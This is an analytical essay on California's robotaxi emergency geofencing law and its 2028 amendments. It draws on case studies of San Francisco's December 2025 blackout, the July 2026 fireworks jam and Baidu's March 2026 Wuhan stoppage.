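The law contains no duty to clear the area within 120 seconds. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an article without a named author, mistakenly describes such a duty and argues that traffic, which is a real problem, makes it impossible to meet.

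Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire captain's message arrives at 6:00 and the company sends its command at 6:01. Sixty of its vehicles are inside the area, and the streets leading out have room for ten more a minute. The last vehicle leaves at about 6:07, six minutes after the company complied. If the streets are jammed, the company has still complied, even though all sixty vehicles are still in the area at 7:00.

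The history of the DMV's regulations supports this reading. The department proposed rules to implement AB 1777 in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on 28 April 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft definition of an "avoidance area" created requirements beyond the statute. The department agreed and rewrote the definition so that the manufacturer must issue direction to its fleet, for the initial duration the official gives or for an extended one. It also aligned its definitions of an emergency and a geofencing message with the statute.

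The commenters had a fair point, since a company cannot clear a traffic jam by sending messages to its own cars. But if a company's duty ends once it sends the command, it has little reason to plan how its vehicles would leave a crowded district. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told a public hearing in March 2026 that the vehicles sometimes travel in a long line, and that if the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). An order to leave could put vehicles in that kind of line.

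An order to avoid an area is easier to carry out than an order to leave, since vehicles outside only have to stay out. But it can leave people stranded. In a wildfire, some of the people who most need a ride are in the danger zone without cars, and the section has no exception for a vehicle on its way to collect them. An official who wants robotaxis to help with an evacuation would have to draw the boundary carefully or delay the order.

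### The 30-second telephone line

The manufacturer must also run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever it has a driverless vehicle on a public road. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. The operator must have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads" and be able to immobilize a vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Each vehicle also needs a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to a remote operator within 30 seconds.

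The person on the emergency line has to know where every vehicle is, so Waymo's ordinary remote assistants, who do not monitor the fleet, are not enough.

The telephone provisions deal with one vehicle at a time, often one the caller can see, which makes a mistake easier to catch. An official who sends a geofencing message from a dispatch centre has no such check, and until 2028 the company has no statutory duty even to confirm that the message arrived. A careful official would follow the message with a call to the emergency line and ask how many vehicles are still in the area.

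### Enforcement through the permit

Section 38751 sets no fine for ignoring an order. It bars the DMV from renewing a permit or approving a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for the telephone line, the voice device and emergency access to the controls. The certification need not cover the geofencing duties, which are in a separate subdivision.

That leaves the DMV's general power over permits. Under its 2018 rules, the department could punish a breach only by suspending or revoking the permit, a severe penalty that would be hard to justify over one late message. The April 2026 regulations added milder measures. The department can now reduce the number of vehicles in an area, restrict where, when and on what types of road they operate, or require a person on board.

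California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the department's warning that vehicles violating a geofence "may be subject to permit restrictions or suspension". The warning concerns vehicles that are in the wrong place, not companies that fail to pass on an order. A company that sent its command on time but left twenty vehicles inside the area would have a good defence under the statute, though the department might not accept it.

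The DMV can also redirect a fleet itself. On 17 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, stating that the vehicles posed an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it, three of which (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) are outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

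That ban affected far more trips than a typical geofencing message would. But a single agency issued it publicly and gave a reason, and Waymo must have known who it came from. Tens of thousands of California officials can send a geofencing message, and the company and the public may never learn why an official sent one.

### Authentication, records and review

Section 38751 does not require the company to authenticate messages, though it may do so. When an official gives notice that they want to send messages, the company could issue a password or an account on a secure website along with the other information. An officer who calls without registering is harder to verify. Two minutes is enough to ring back a dispatch centre if somebody there picks up, but the section makes no allowance for the time this takes. A company worried about its permit might prefer to obey first and check later,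 which would expose it to forged orders like those that have already stopped trains in Poland and sent taxis into a traffic jam in Moscow.

The statute also sets no limit on the size of the area. "San Francisco" is a customary way of identifying a location, and an order to leave the city would send every Waymo vehicle in service there towards a few bridges and main roads at once. The vehicles would also have to stay off the freeways for as long as the November ban lasts. A court would be unlikely to call such an order sensible, but the company would have to start carrying it out within two minutes, long before a judge could review it.

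Conflicting orders raise a similar problem, because the section doesn't determine which one prevails. For example, the fire department might send vehicles east out of a district while the police close the streets on that side. Human drivers would see the police cars and turn around, but a fleet operator would have two valid messages and might not know that the departments hadn't spoken to each other.

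Section 38751 does not require the official or the company to keep a record of the order. A well-run company will log it for its own protection, and dispatch centres commonly record their calls, but nobody has to publish or compare these records. Passengers have no right to be notified either, and may find out only when the vehicle turns around or lets them out early.

No agency has to review an order afterwards. Somebody harmed by a bad order could still go to court, but only after learning that it existed. Jacqueline Rosa could challenge Leonia's closures because the council had voted on them and put up signs. A passenger whose robotaxi takes a long detour cannot tell whether an official ordered it.

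There is good reason to keep an emergency order short and simple, since a dispatcher dealing with a wildfire has no time to fill in a long form or wait for approval. But an automatic log and a review the following week would not delay the order.

The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin of California proposed in July 2026, has some of these safeguards. A geofence notice could last up to 72 hours, and the sender could rescind it early or reissue it if the hazard continued. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Transportation would have to issue a rule setting out how agencies issue notices and companies receive them. That rule would be an obvious place to require authentication. Violations would carry federal civil penalties (Fischer, *Green Lights and Red Flags*, 2026).

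In other ways the bill would give officials more power than California does. Any federal, state, tribal or local agency could send a notice, and could do so for any "other safety hazard," even one that was neither sudden nor unexpected. The two minutes would start when the official issued the notice, not when the company received it. After that, a vehicle could operate in the area only to leave it. This comes closer to regulating what the vehicles do, while still allowing for one stuck in traffic on its way out. Waymo's head of federal policy, Tiffany Moore, responded that the company supports efforts to standardize how developers work with first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

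### Protests, fireworks and festivals

Whether an official could use section 38751 to keep robotaxis away from a protest depends on the meaning of "unexpected". A march that organisers announced weeks earlier is not a sudden occurrence, and an order that covered its route merely because people were marching would be hard to defend. A crowd that gathers without warning and blocks the entrance to a hospital probably would qualify, since it threatens health and an essential public service. Many protests fall between these cases. If someone starts breaking windows during a peaceful march, that is a sudden threat to property, and an officer could lawfully order vehicles away from that street. It is less clear whether the officer could order them out of the whole district for the rest of the night.

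The burden on protesters would usually be modest because they could still walk, cycle or take a bus. It would be heavier for people who cannot, such as someone with a disability who relied on a robotaxi to get there or home. The order also has a plausible safety justification, since a driverless car surrounded by a crowd endangers its passengers and the people around it. Both considerations depend on facts that the message does not have to include. If the message had to state the nature of the emergency in one sentence, a court could at least compare that sentence with what happened.

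Crowds at planned events cause a different problem, which appeared three days after the section took effect. On 4 July 2026, thousands of people went to watch fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, later wrote to the state that Waymo's vehicles were struggling with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, they had stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and trapped city shuttle buses. KQED reported that more than 30 became stuck in the only parking area for the show, and tow trucks removed several whose batteries had died.

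According to Live in the Future, nobody sent a geofencing message that night. An official who had given notice on the day the law took effect might have had to wait until mid-August for the companies' instructions. A message probably would not have helped much once traffic had jammed, because the vehicles could not leave even if their operator told them to. An afternoon order to avoid the waterfront could have kept most of them out, but at that point there was only a large crowd arriving for a scheduled event, which is not an emergency under the statute. The section therefore gives officials the clearest authority when an order is least likely to work.

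San Francisco took a different approach to its next big waterfront event, Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show held in October 2026. The city's transport agency kept Waymo and Zoox out of the Presidio and large parts of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city had never drawn a geofence for Fleet Week, though it commonly does for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. The restrictions included a ban on pick-ups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*).

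This geofence probably rested on the companies' cooperation rather than on section 38751, because a festival with a published schedule is neither sudden nor unexpected. Live in the Future lists planned events with closed areas among the triggers in the DMV's regulations, but that is hard to reconcile with the department's statement that it matched its definition of an emergency to the statute. KQED noted in July that the mayor has little authority to set standards for these vehicles, even in San Francisco. If a company declined to stay away from the next festival, the city might have no quick way to keep its vehicles out.

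There is little evidence of how the emergency power works in practice. Live in the Future wrote in late July 2026 that no official had yet sent a message under AB 1777. That publication is a weak source for such a broad claim, and its report covers only the power's first three weeks. Neither the state nor the companies appear to have published a count since. The main questions about the two-minute rule are therefore unanswered: how long a real order takes to reach the vehicles, how many leave the area, and what happens to the traffic around them.

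### What changes in July 2028

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. The bill changed a great deal before it passed, and some summaries still describe provisions that the legislature dropped. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) opens with one of these summaries, above the signed text that contradicts it. The table compares the March 2026 version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, with the signed law.

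| Subject | March 2026 version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one assistant or driver for every three robotaxis | No ratio, but enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident |
| Location and licences | Remote assistants, remote drivers and on-site technicians in the United States, with Californian licences | Remote drivers only, in the United States, with a licence valid in California |
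| On-site technicians | At the scene within 10 minutes | Dispatched immediately, with DMV guidelines on reasonable response times |
| Manual control | An emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle | For vehicles without manual controls, remote staff who can put them in neutral, move them or turn them off |
| Blocking traffic | $1,000 after 5 minutes and $5,000 after 30, even without an emergency | No penalty unless the vehicle interferes with emergency or police work |

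SB 1246 adds one step to the geofencing procedure. The manufacturer will have two minutes to acknowledge a message to the official who sent it. This is useful because an official who hears nothing can try again or call the emergency line. But the acknowledgment confirms only that the manufacturer has received the message. The law does not require the manufacturer to send a further message once the vehicles have left the area, or to list any that couldn't leave.

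The most important new provisions deal with a "fleetwide emergency system or system failure", the legal counterpart of a common-cause failure. An earlier version covered any event that affected, or could affect, "multiple" vehicles running on the same software, communications, navigation or operational system, wherever they were. Two stalled cars in different cities might have met that definition. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned in July that notices about minor incidents could overload officials, and suggested a threshold based on the number, proportion or density of vehicles affected.

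The final definition still requires the failure to originate in shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. The failure must now immobilize "a substantial number" of one manufacturer's vehicles within a local jurisdiction, leave them unable to operate safely or do their intended driving, or be likely to do so. If it may create a traffic hazard or impede an emergency response, the manufacturer must immediately tell the affected cities and their emergency dispatchers where the vehicles are and what state they are in. If the manufacturer cannot recover the vehicles remotely, it must send technicians where appropriate.

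This is a clear improvement on "multiple", but the legislature did not adopt the numerical threshold the committee suggested. Thirty vehicles, only about 2.5% of Waymo's estimated fleet in San Francisco, were enough to block the parking area on 4 July. The company could also argue that the crowd caused that jam, not its software. The city would reply that the vehicles all responded to the crowd in the same way because they ran the same software. Both arguments are reasonable, and a company should not have to settle them before deciding whether to alert the dispatchers. The DMV could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a numerical threshold for each city.

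The technicians may work for the manufacturer or a contractor, and they must have the authority and ability to move a vehicle by hand or tow it. An emergency official can request one whenever remote staff cannot reasonably deal with the problem. For these requests, the law expands the term "emergency response official" to include traffic-control and parking-enforcement staff. That wider definition applies to the new chapter on technicians and fleetwide failures, while section 38751 keeps its old one. A parking officer will therefore have a clear right to request a technician but no clear right to send a geofencing message. The officer could argue that the old definition's open-ended list covers parking staff too, but the legislature's choice to add them in only one place weakens that argument.

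From July 2028, manufacturers must also keep records of how they respond to fleetwide failures, emergency events and requests from emergency officials, and submit them to the DMV every quarter. The department will publish summary statistics for each company. A geofencing message is arguably a request from an emergency official, so these records could provide the first public count of these messages. But only the companies will supply records, and officials will still have no duty to record why they sent an order.

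City attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue for civil penalties. A court may impose up to $5,000 for each breach of the rules on technicians and notices of fleetwide failure. It may also impose up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with emergency or police work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Thirty such vehicles could cost a company $300,000, though the court could reduce this for circumstances beyond the company's control.

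Neither penalty applies to the geofencing duties, which remain in section 38751, so a city will not be able to sue a company under the new law merely for ignoring an order or acknowledging it late. The city could seek the larger penalty if a vehicle that should have left then blocked a fire engine, provided an official had requested a technician and half an hour had passed.

### The dispute over SB 1246

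The industry objected mainly to the timing. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that AB 1777 and the DMV's regulations were about to take effect and already covered many of the same issues, so the legislature should first see how they worked. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) added that the state should regulate performance, not prescribe staffing levels, and objected that a ratio of staff to vehicles does not reflect how often the vehicles need help. Opponents also called the 10-minute deadline for technicians infeasible because some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits.

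These were good arguments against the March version, and the legislature largely accepted them. It removed the ratio and the 10-minute deadline, and it delayed the law until July 2028, which gave AB 1777 two years to operate on its own.

Supporters of SB 1246 relied mainly on past incidents. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes a vehicle stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to reach and move it. The service workers' union SEIU, which sponsored the bill, pointed to San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, when emergency staff waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, made the cities' case that companies had no duty to send anyone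 to the scene, which left local emergency crews to deal with stalled vehicles.

The 2025 examples do not show that AB 1777 is inadequate, because its 30-second rule was not yet in force. The cities' stronger argument is that a remote operator who answers immediately still cannot move a car with a dead battery, as was clear on the Fourth of July, when AB 1777 was already law.

The legislature would also have learned little about geofencing by waiting. The DMV's April regulations require companies to report stalled vehicles, which will help measure one part of AB 1777. But the statute doesn't require anyone to record a geofencing message until 2028, so two years of orders could pass without anyone outside the companies and agencies involved knowing whether the orders worked.

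## San Francisco's blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and many of Waymo's vehicles stopped at or in the middle of dark junctions. They were waiting for remote assistants to confirm that they could cross, and the assistants could not keep up with the requests. Nobody had broken into Waymo's systems or sent the fleet a bad order.

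The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, later sent Waymo written questions about the day. With Waymo's answers and the city's filing, we can reconstruct events fairly closely.

### From noon to midnight

Most of the clock times come from Waymo's (2026) response to the CPUC and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

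The first traffic lights failed around noon. Waymo says its vehicles had no notable difficulty with the failed lights for the next five hours. The vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the driving system also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and the vehicle waits for the answer.

The city sent firefighters to the substation at 2:18 p.m. The first crew arrived two minutes later and found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic. The firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 homes and businesses.

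At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling vehicles back to its depot because its own buildings had lost power, but it kept carrying passengers. Two hours later, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and responses slowed.

At 5:14 the city dispatched an ambulance to Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo vehicle blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 to have the vehicle moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

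At 5:32, dispatchers sent firefighters to a burning building near Grant Avenue and sent the robotaxi companies an "avoid the area" message, which they repeated at 5:37. One fire crew got through, but a Waymo vehicle blocked another. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from the following week, the company told its vehicles to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves. Releasing them gradually reduced the risk of a new queue. Service resumed on Sunday evening except in places that still had no power, according to a second report by Fortune (2025).

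Problems continued after the pause. The city traced 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. People often report a jam some time after it forms, so the timing does not prove that the recall made things worse. But a vehicle returning to a depot still has to cross dark junctions, with or without a passenger, and may send a confirmation request at each one.

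### Who gave the orders

No public official gave Waymo a binding order to move its fleet that day. California's emergency geofencing law would not take effect for another six months, so the city's messages about the Grant Avenue fire were requests. Mayor Daniel Lurie also asked Waymo's chief executive to take the company's cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

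Waymo itself issued the fleet commands at 3:00 and 5:55. An operator needs no permission to stop its service. Waymo's blog post links the pause to the length of the outage and to the city's advice that residents stay off the streets, and does not mention the mayor's call. Neither filing gives the time of that call, so it is unclear whether the call prompted the pause.

Waymo could probably have avoided most of the trouble by stopping earlier. By 3:00 it knew that the outage was serious enough to shut down its own facilities, and its vehicles were still crossing junctions without much delay. A full recall at that point would have had two hours to work before the backlog formed. It would also have stranded customers during a blackout to prevent a problem that had not yet appeared.

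The city had needed the mayor's help once before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers sent several "avoid the area" messages and spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. The company acted after the mayor sent a text message. That channel is quick, but it depends on one person being available and on there being only one company to contact.

Under the law now in force, Waymo would have had 30 seconds to answer the dispatcher's call and until 5:34 to direct its fleet away from the Grant Avenue fire. A quick answer would certainly have helped. The order to redirect the fleet might have helped less, because a vehicle waiting for permission to cross a junction would still need that permission from the operator after receiving a new destination.

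### What the numbers count

Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 "stoppage events" there, an average of almost two per vehicle. The CPUC defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) incorrectly refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also counted stops as vehicles.

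More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, but this figure counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo points out, however, that the total includes vehicles caught in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another vehicle, and that only a manual review could establish which of them needed help.

More than 60 Waymo vehicles did not resume driving on their own. A company spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that emergency crews moved two. The city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved vehicles, and it thinks this is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than recording each incident.

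Waymo also reported that its vehicles successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Dividing the stoppages by this number would not give a valid failure rate, because many of the stoppages had other causes.

Telephone records show that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., spending a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on them. One call took 53 minutes, about a third of that time, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, though the large majority of those calls had nothing to do with robotaxis.

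According to dispatch records, Waymo vehicles affected three fire department responses: the substation, the ambulance and the Grant Avenue fire. Seven of the 42 incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city admits that it cannot separate the harm the robotaxis caused from the harm the blackout would have caused anyway.

### What Waymo kept back

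At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative, Jack Stoddard, declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, the company disclosed both in its written response. It said it was providing the stoppage figures voluntarily and still claimed confidentiality for its regular quarterly reports.

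The CPUC had also asked how long the stops lasted and whether the vehicles had passengers. Waymo's response gives no durations. On passengers, it describes the company's general practice of telling them to stay seated and belted, though they are free to get out. Waymo also said that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC needed to address in its current rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements.

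A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, accepted full responsibility for "communication gaps" on the evening of the blackout. According to SFCTA, the company would not say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic, when it would have more capacity to respond, or what its ratio of remote staff to vehicles was. However, KQED's report of the hearing includes the company's national figures for remote staff and vehicles.

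Some of this secrecy is understandable, because competitors would like to know how often Waymo's vehicles need help and how many people it takes to provide it. The case for hiding where a vehicle stopped, and for how long, is much weaker, because anyone on the pavement could have seen it. San Francisco needs those details to work out which fire stations and bus routes are most exposed, but it can't see the reports that contain them. The city has asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims over stoppages and to require emergency plans that companies test in joint exercises with the city. If the CPUC won't go that far, it could appoint an independent assessor like the one in Amsterdam's navigation pilot.

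### Why the queue grew

The numbers in this example are invented. During a blackout, 600 vehicles are on the road, and each requests confirmation of a dark signal once every 10 minutes. Together they send 60 requests a minute. Twenty assistants are available, and each takes half a minute to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute.

At first the backlog grows by 20 vehicles a minute, but the growth slows because stopped vehicles do not reach new junctions. About 130 vehicles are stopped after 10 minutes and about 190 after half an hour, and the number levels off at 200. The other 400 then send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can handle. Each vehicle drives for 10 minutes, waits for 5, and drives again.

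In general, if there are *N* vehicles, the assistants can give *m* answers a minute, and a vehicle drives for *Z* minutes between requests, then once the assistants are fully occupied,

average wait = *N*/*m* − *Z*

which here is 600/40 − 10 = 5 minutes.

The wait becomes noticeable only when the fleet is too large for the assistants to keep up. With 350 vehicles, they keep up and nobody outside the company notices a problem. With 600, the wait is 5 minutes, and with 1,200 it is 20. An operator can therefore run close to the limit for years without learning about it from daily experience. This pattern fits Waymo's statement that the confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages, and may explain why the first five hours of this outage went smoothly.

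The calculation also assumes that a vehicle can move once it has its answer. In images from that Saturday, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wasted because the vehicle in front hasn't moved, and by the time it does, the junction has changed and the vehicle behind has to send a new request. The assistants then release only 30 vehicles a minute, the wait doubles to 10 minutes, and half the fleet is standing. If half the answers are wasted, the wait is 20 minutes and 400 of the 600 vehicles are standing. More standing vehicles mean more wasted answers, which make the wait longer still.

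Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not this second effect. Smith, speculating about the causes soon after the blackout, suggested that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests might produce spiralling delays. Clearing such a jam may require freeing certain vehicles first, which is difficult if the system handles every request separately.

On an ordinary day, it makes sense for a vehicle to ask for confirmation, because doing so takes a few seconds and might prevent a collision. Testing a single vehicle would not reveal a problem, since an assistant would always be free. But the safety of the check depends on vehicles needing help at different times, and in a blackout they need it together. This was a common-cause failure, because the vehicles relied on the same group of human assistants, who could not keep up.

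How a vehicle behaved when it received no answer also mattered. Other drivers can steer around one car stopped at a junction, but several stopped cars can block it. A time limit might have helped. For example, after a minute without an answer, a vehicle could have turned right or, if it could reach the kerb, pulled over.

Waymo has a good reason to be cautious with each vehicle, because a wrong decision at a dark junction can kill someone, while a stopped robotaxi only delays most of the people behind it. That reason is less persuasive once the stopped vehicles hold up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

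### Telling the fleet about the blackout

An operator therefore has two main remedies. The first is to increase the number of assistants in the example from twenty to thirty, which would eliminate the queue, but the extra ten would have to be available within minutes. The second is to have the vehicles ask less often. If each vehicle requested confirmation every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the fleet would send 30 requests a minute, which the original twenty assistants could handle.

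Waymo changed both its staffing and its software. Cooper told the March hearing that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. The software change was larger. According to Waymo's blog post, the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited a fleet of its size. By 30 January the company had an internal alert that responds to a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles there the reason the lights are off and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that vehicles in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

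Marking a region is a fleet command, because one map entry changes how every vehicle inside the boundary treats a dark junction. If the region is too small, the backlog can return just outside it, and if it is too large, vehicles lose a safety check in places where they could have kept it. The marker also might not reach the vehicles if a blackout took down the mobile network.

The 7,000 crossings in December are encouraging, but they don't settle whether vehicles cross dark junctions safely without the check, because an assistant approved some of them. It would help to know how often assistants refused. If they almost never did, Waymo gave up very little by dropping the check, but if they refused one request in fifty, a long blackout would produce many crossings that a person would have stopped.

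There is no good public evidence yet that the change works. Waymo reported that it had installed the new features, but that does not show they prevent a backlog, and no outage of similar size appears to have tested them since. The joint exercises that San Francisco asked for would be an inexpensive way to test them. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software. At the hearing, four months before the emergency geofencing law took effect, Cooper would not commit to that.

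### Stuck in the crowd on the Fourth of July

The jam at the Fourth of July fireworks happened six months after the blackout. An order to leave would probably have come too late that night, and the details of the jam show what would have prevented the vehicles from following it.

More than 100,000 people came to the northern edge of the city, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Lurie had encouraged them to walk, cycle, take public transport or use ride-hailing services, so the city's advice probably brought in some of the robotaxis. The Golden Gate Bridge, one of the few ways out, was closed to traffic.

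*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a long line of stalled Waymo vehicles blocked Edie Road, a connecting road in the Presidio. Uber told the city's supervisors that at 9 p.m. two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less. Uber competes with Waymo and blamed it for the jam, but these figures mainly show that human drivers could not get out either. One bus passenger told KQED that the bus had travelled less than a block in 45 minutes. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants regulators to consider banning Waymo from the streets during major events, but even he called the stalled vehicles only one part of what went wrong.

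The vehicles on Edie Road had no free street to leave by. In the formula from the earlier example of 300 diverted robotaxis, delay grows without limit as a street's spare capacity approaches zero.

An order might not have reached every vehicle either. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo's vehicles may have better connections than a spectator's phone, so these reports suggest but don't prove that the vehicles lost service too. Koopman told the station that a vehicle without communications cannot get help and stays stuck.

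Waymo would not tell KQED how many of its vehicles ran out of charge while idling. Each one that did needed a tow truck, which had to get through the same traffic.

The last resort is for someone at the scene to take over the vehicle and move it by hand. In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Lurie cited reports that these manual overrides "did not work as designed" that night, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The account is second-hand and doesn't establish how many vehicles were affected or what failed. If it is right, it is more worrying than the jam, because emergency crews turn to the override when remote help has failed.

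Lurie asked the state for an override that works, more openness from the companies around major events, and proof that their systems can handle a large incident. Keeping robotaxis out of an area in advance, as the city did for Fleet Week in October, avoids having to get them out later. Smith told ABC7 that such bans could work for a while but not permanently, because a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency-room technician has to reach the hospital. Bans will become more disruptive as people come to rely more on robotaxis for trips like these.

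## The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026

At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, a city in central China, on the evening of Tuesday, 31 March 2026, many of them on fast elevated roads. It was an ordinary evening, whereas San Francisco's robotaxis jammed during a blackout and a holiday crowd. Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have published the cause.

### The evening of 31 March

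Police began receiving reports of stopped vehicles at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The stoppage had probably started some minutes earlier. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a passenger surnamed Zhou, who got in at around 8:30 and whose car stopped suddenly a little over ten minutes later.

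TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some vehicles standing in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A passenger surnamed Lu was on the Third Ring Road with trucks speeding past on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic.

The figure of at least 100 vehicles comes from a traffic officer in a video by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city, so the fault may have stopped only about a tenth of them. Nobody has explained what happened to the rest, or how many were on the road at the time. Knowing this would help locate the fault, for example in one group of servers or one software version.

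Screens in the vehicles told passengers that staff would arrive in five minutes. One passenger pressed the SOS button, got an answer within seconds and walked away. Others waited much longer, some for nearly two hours. In WIRED's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways*, a student says that she and two friends took half an hour to reach customer service, then waited another hour for staff who never came. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that a livestreamer stuck on an expressway eventually called the police, who found someone to drive the car to safety.

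WIRED found evidence of at least three collisions. One man wrote that he was driving at over 40 miles an hour when the car ahead swerved around a stopped robotaxi, and he hit the robotaxi. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 18 metres a second, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react needs roughly 50 metres to stop. A driver following one second behind a car that swerves 20 metres before the robotaxi has about 38 metres, and would hit it at nearly 30 miles an hour.

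Police reported no injuries. Baidu did not respond to journalists, and when City News Service called Apollo Go's customer service, the representative claimed not to know of any widespread malfunction. Zhou said Apollo Go still charged her the full fare.

### What is known about the cause

The only official finding came from police, who said around midnight that a "system malfunction" had probably caused the stoppage and that the investigation was continuing. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the conclusions, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

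Most unofficial accounts attribute the stoppage to the connection between the vehicles and Baidu's servers. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that an automated message in Lu's vehicle mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many vehicles stopping together pointed to a communication breakdown rather than a failure of the driving software. That is plausible, but a faulty update or an expired security certificate can also stop many vehicles at once.

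By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was stating as fact, without giving a source, that the vehicles stopped where they were because they had lost contact with the cloud. Although this theory has become more familiar since March, little new public evidence for it has emerged.

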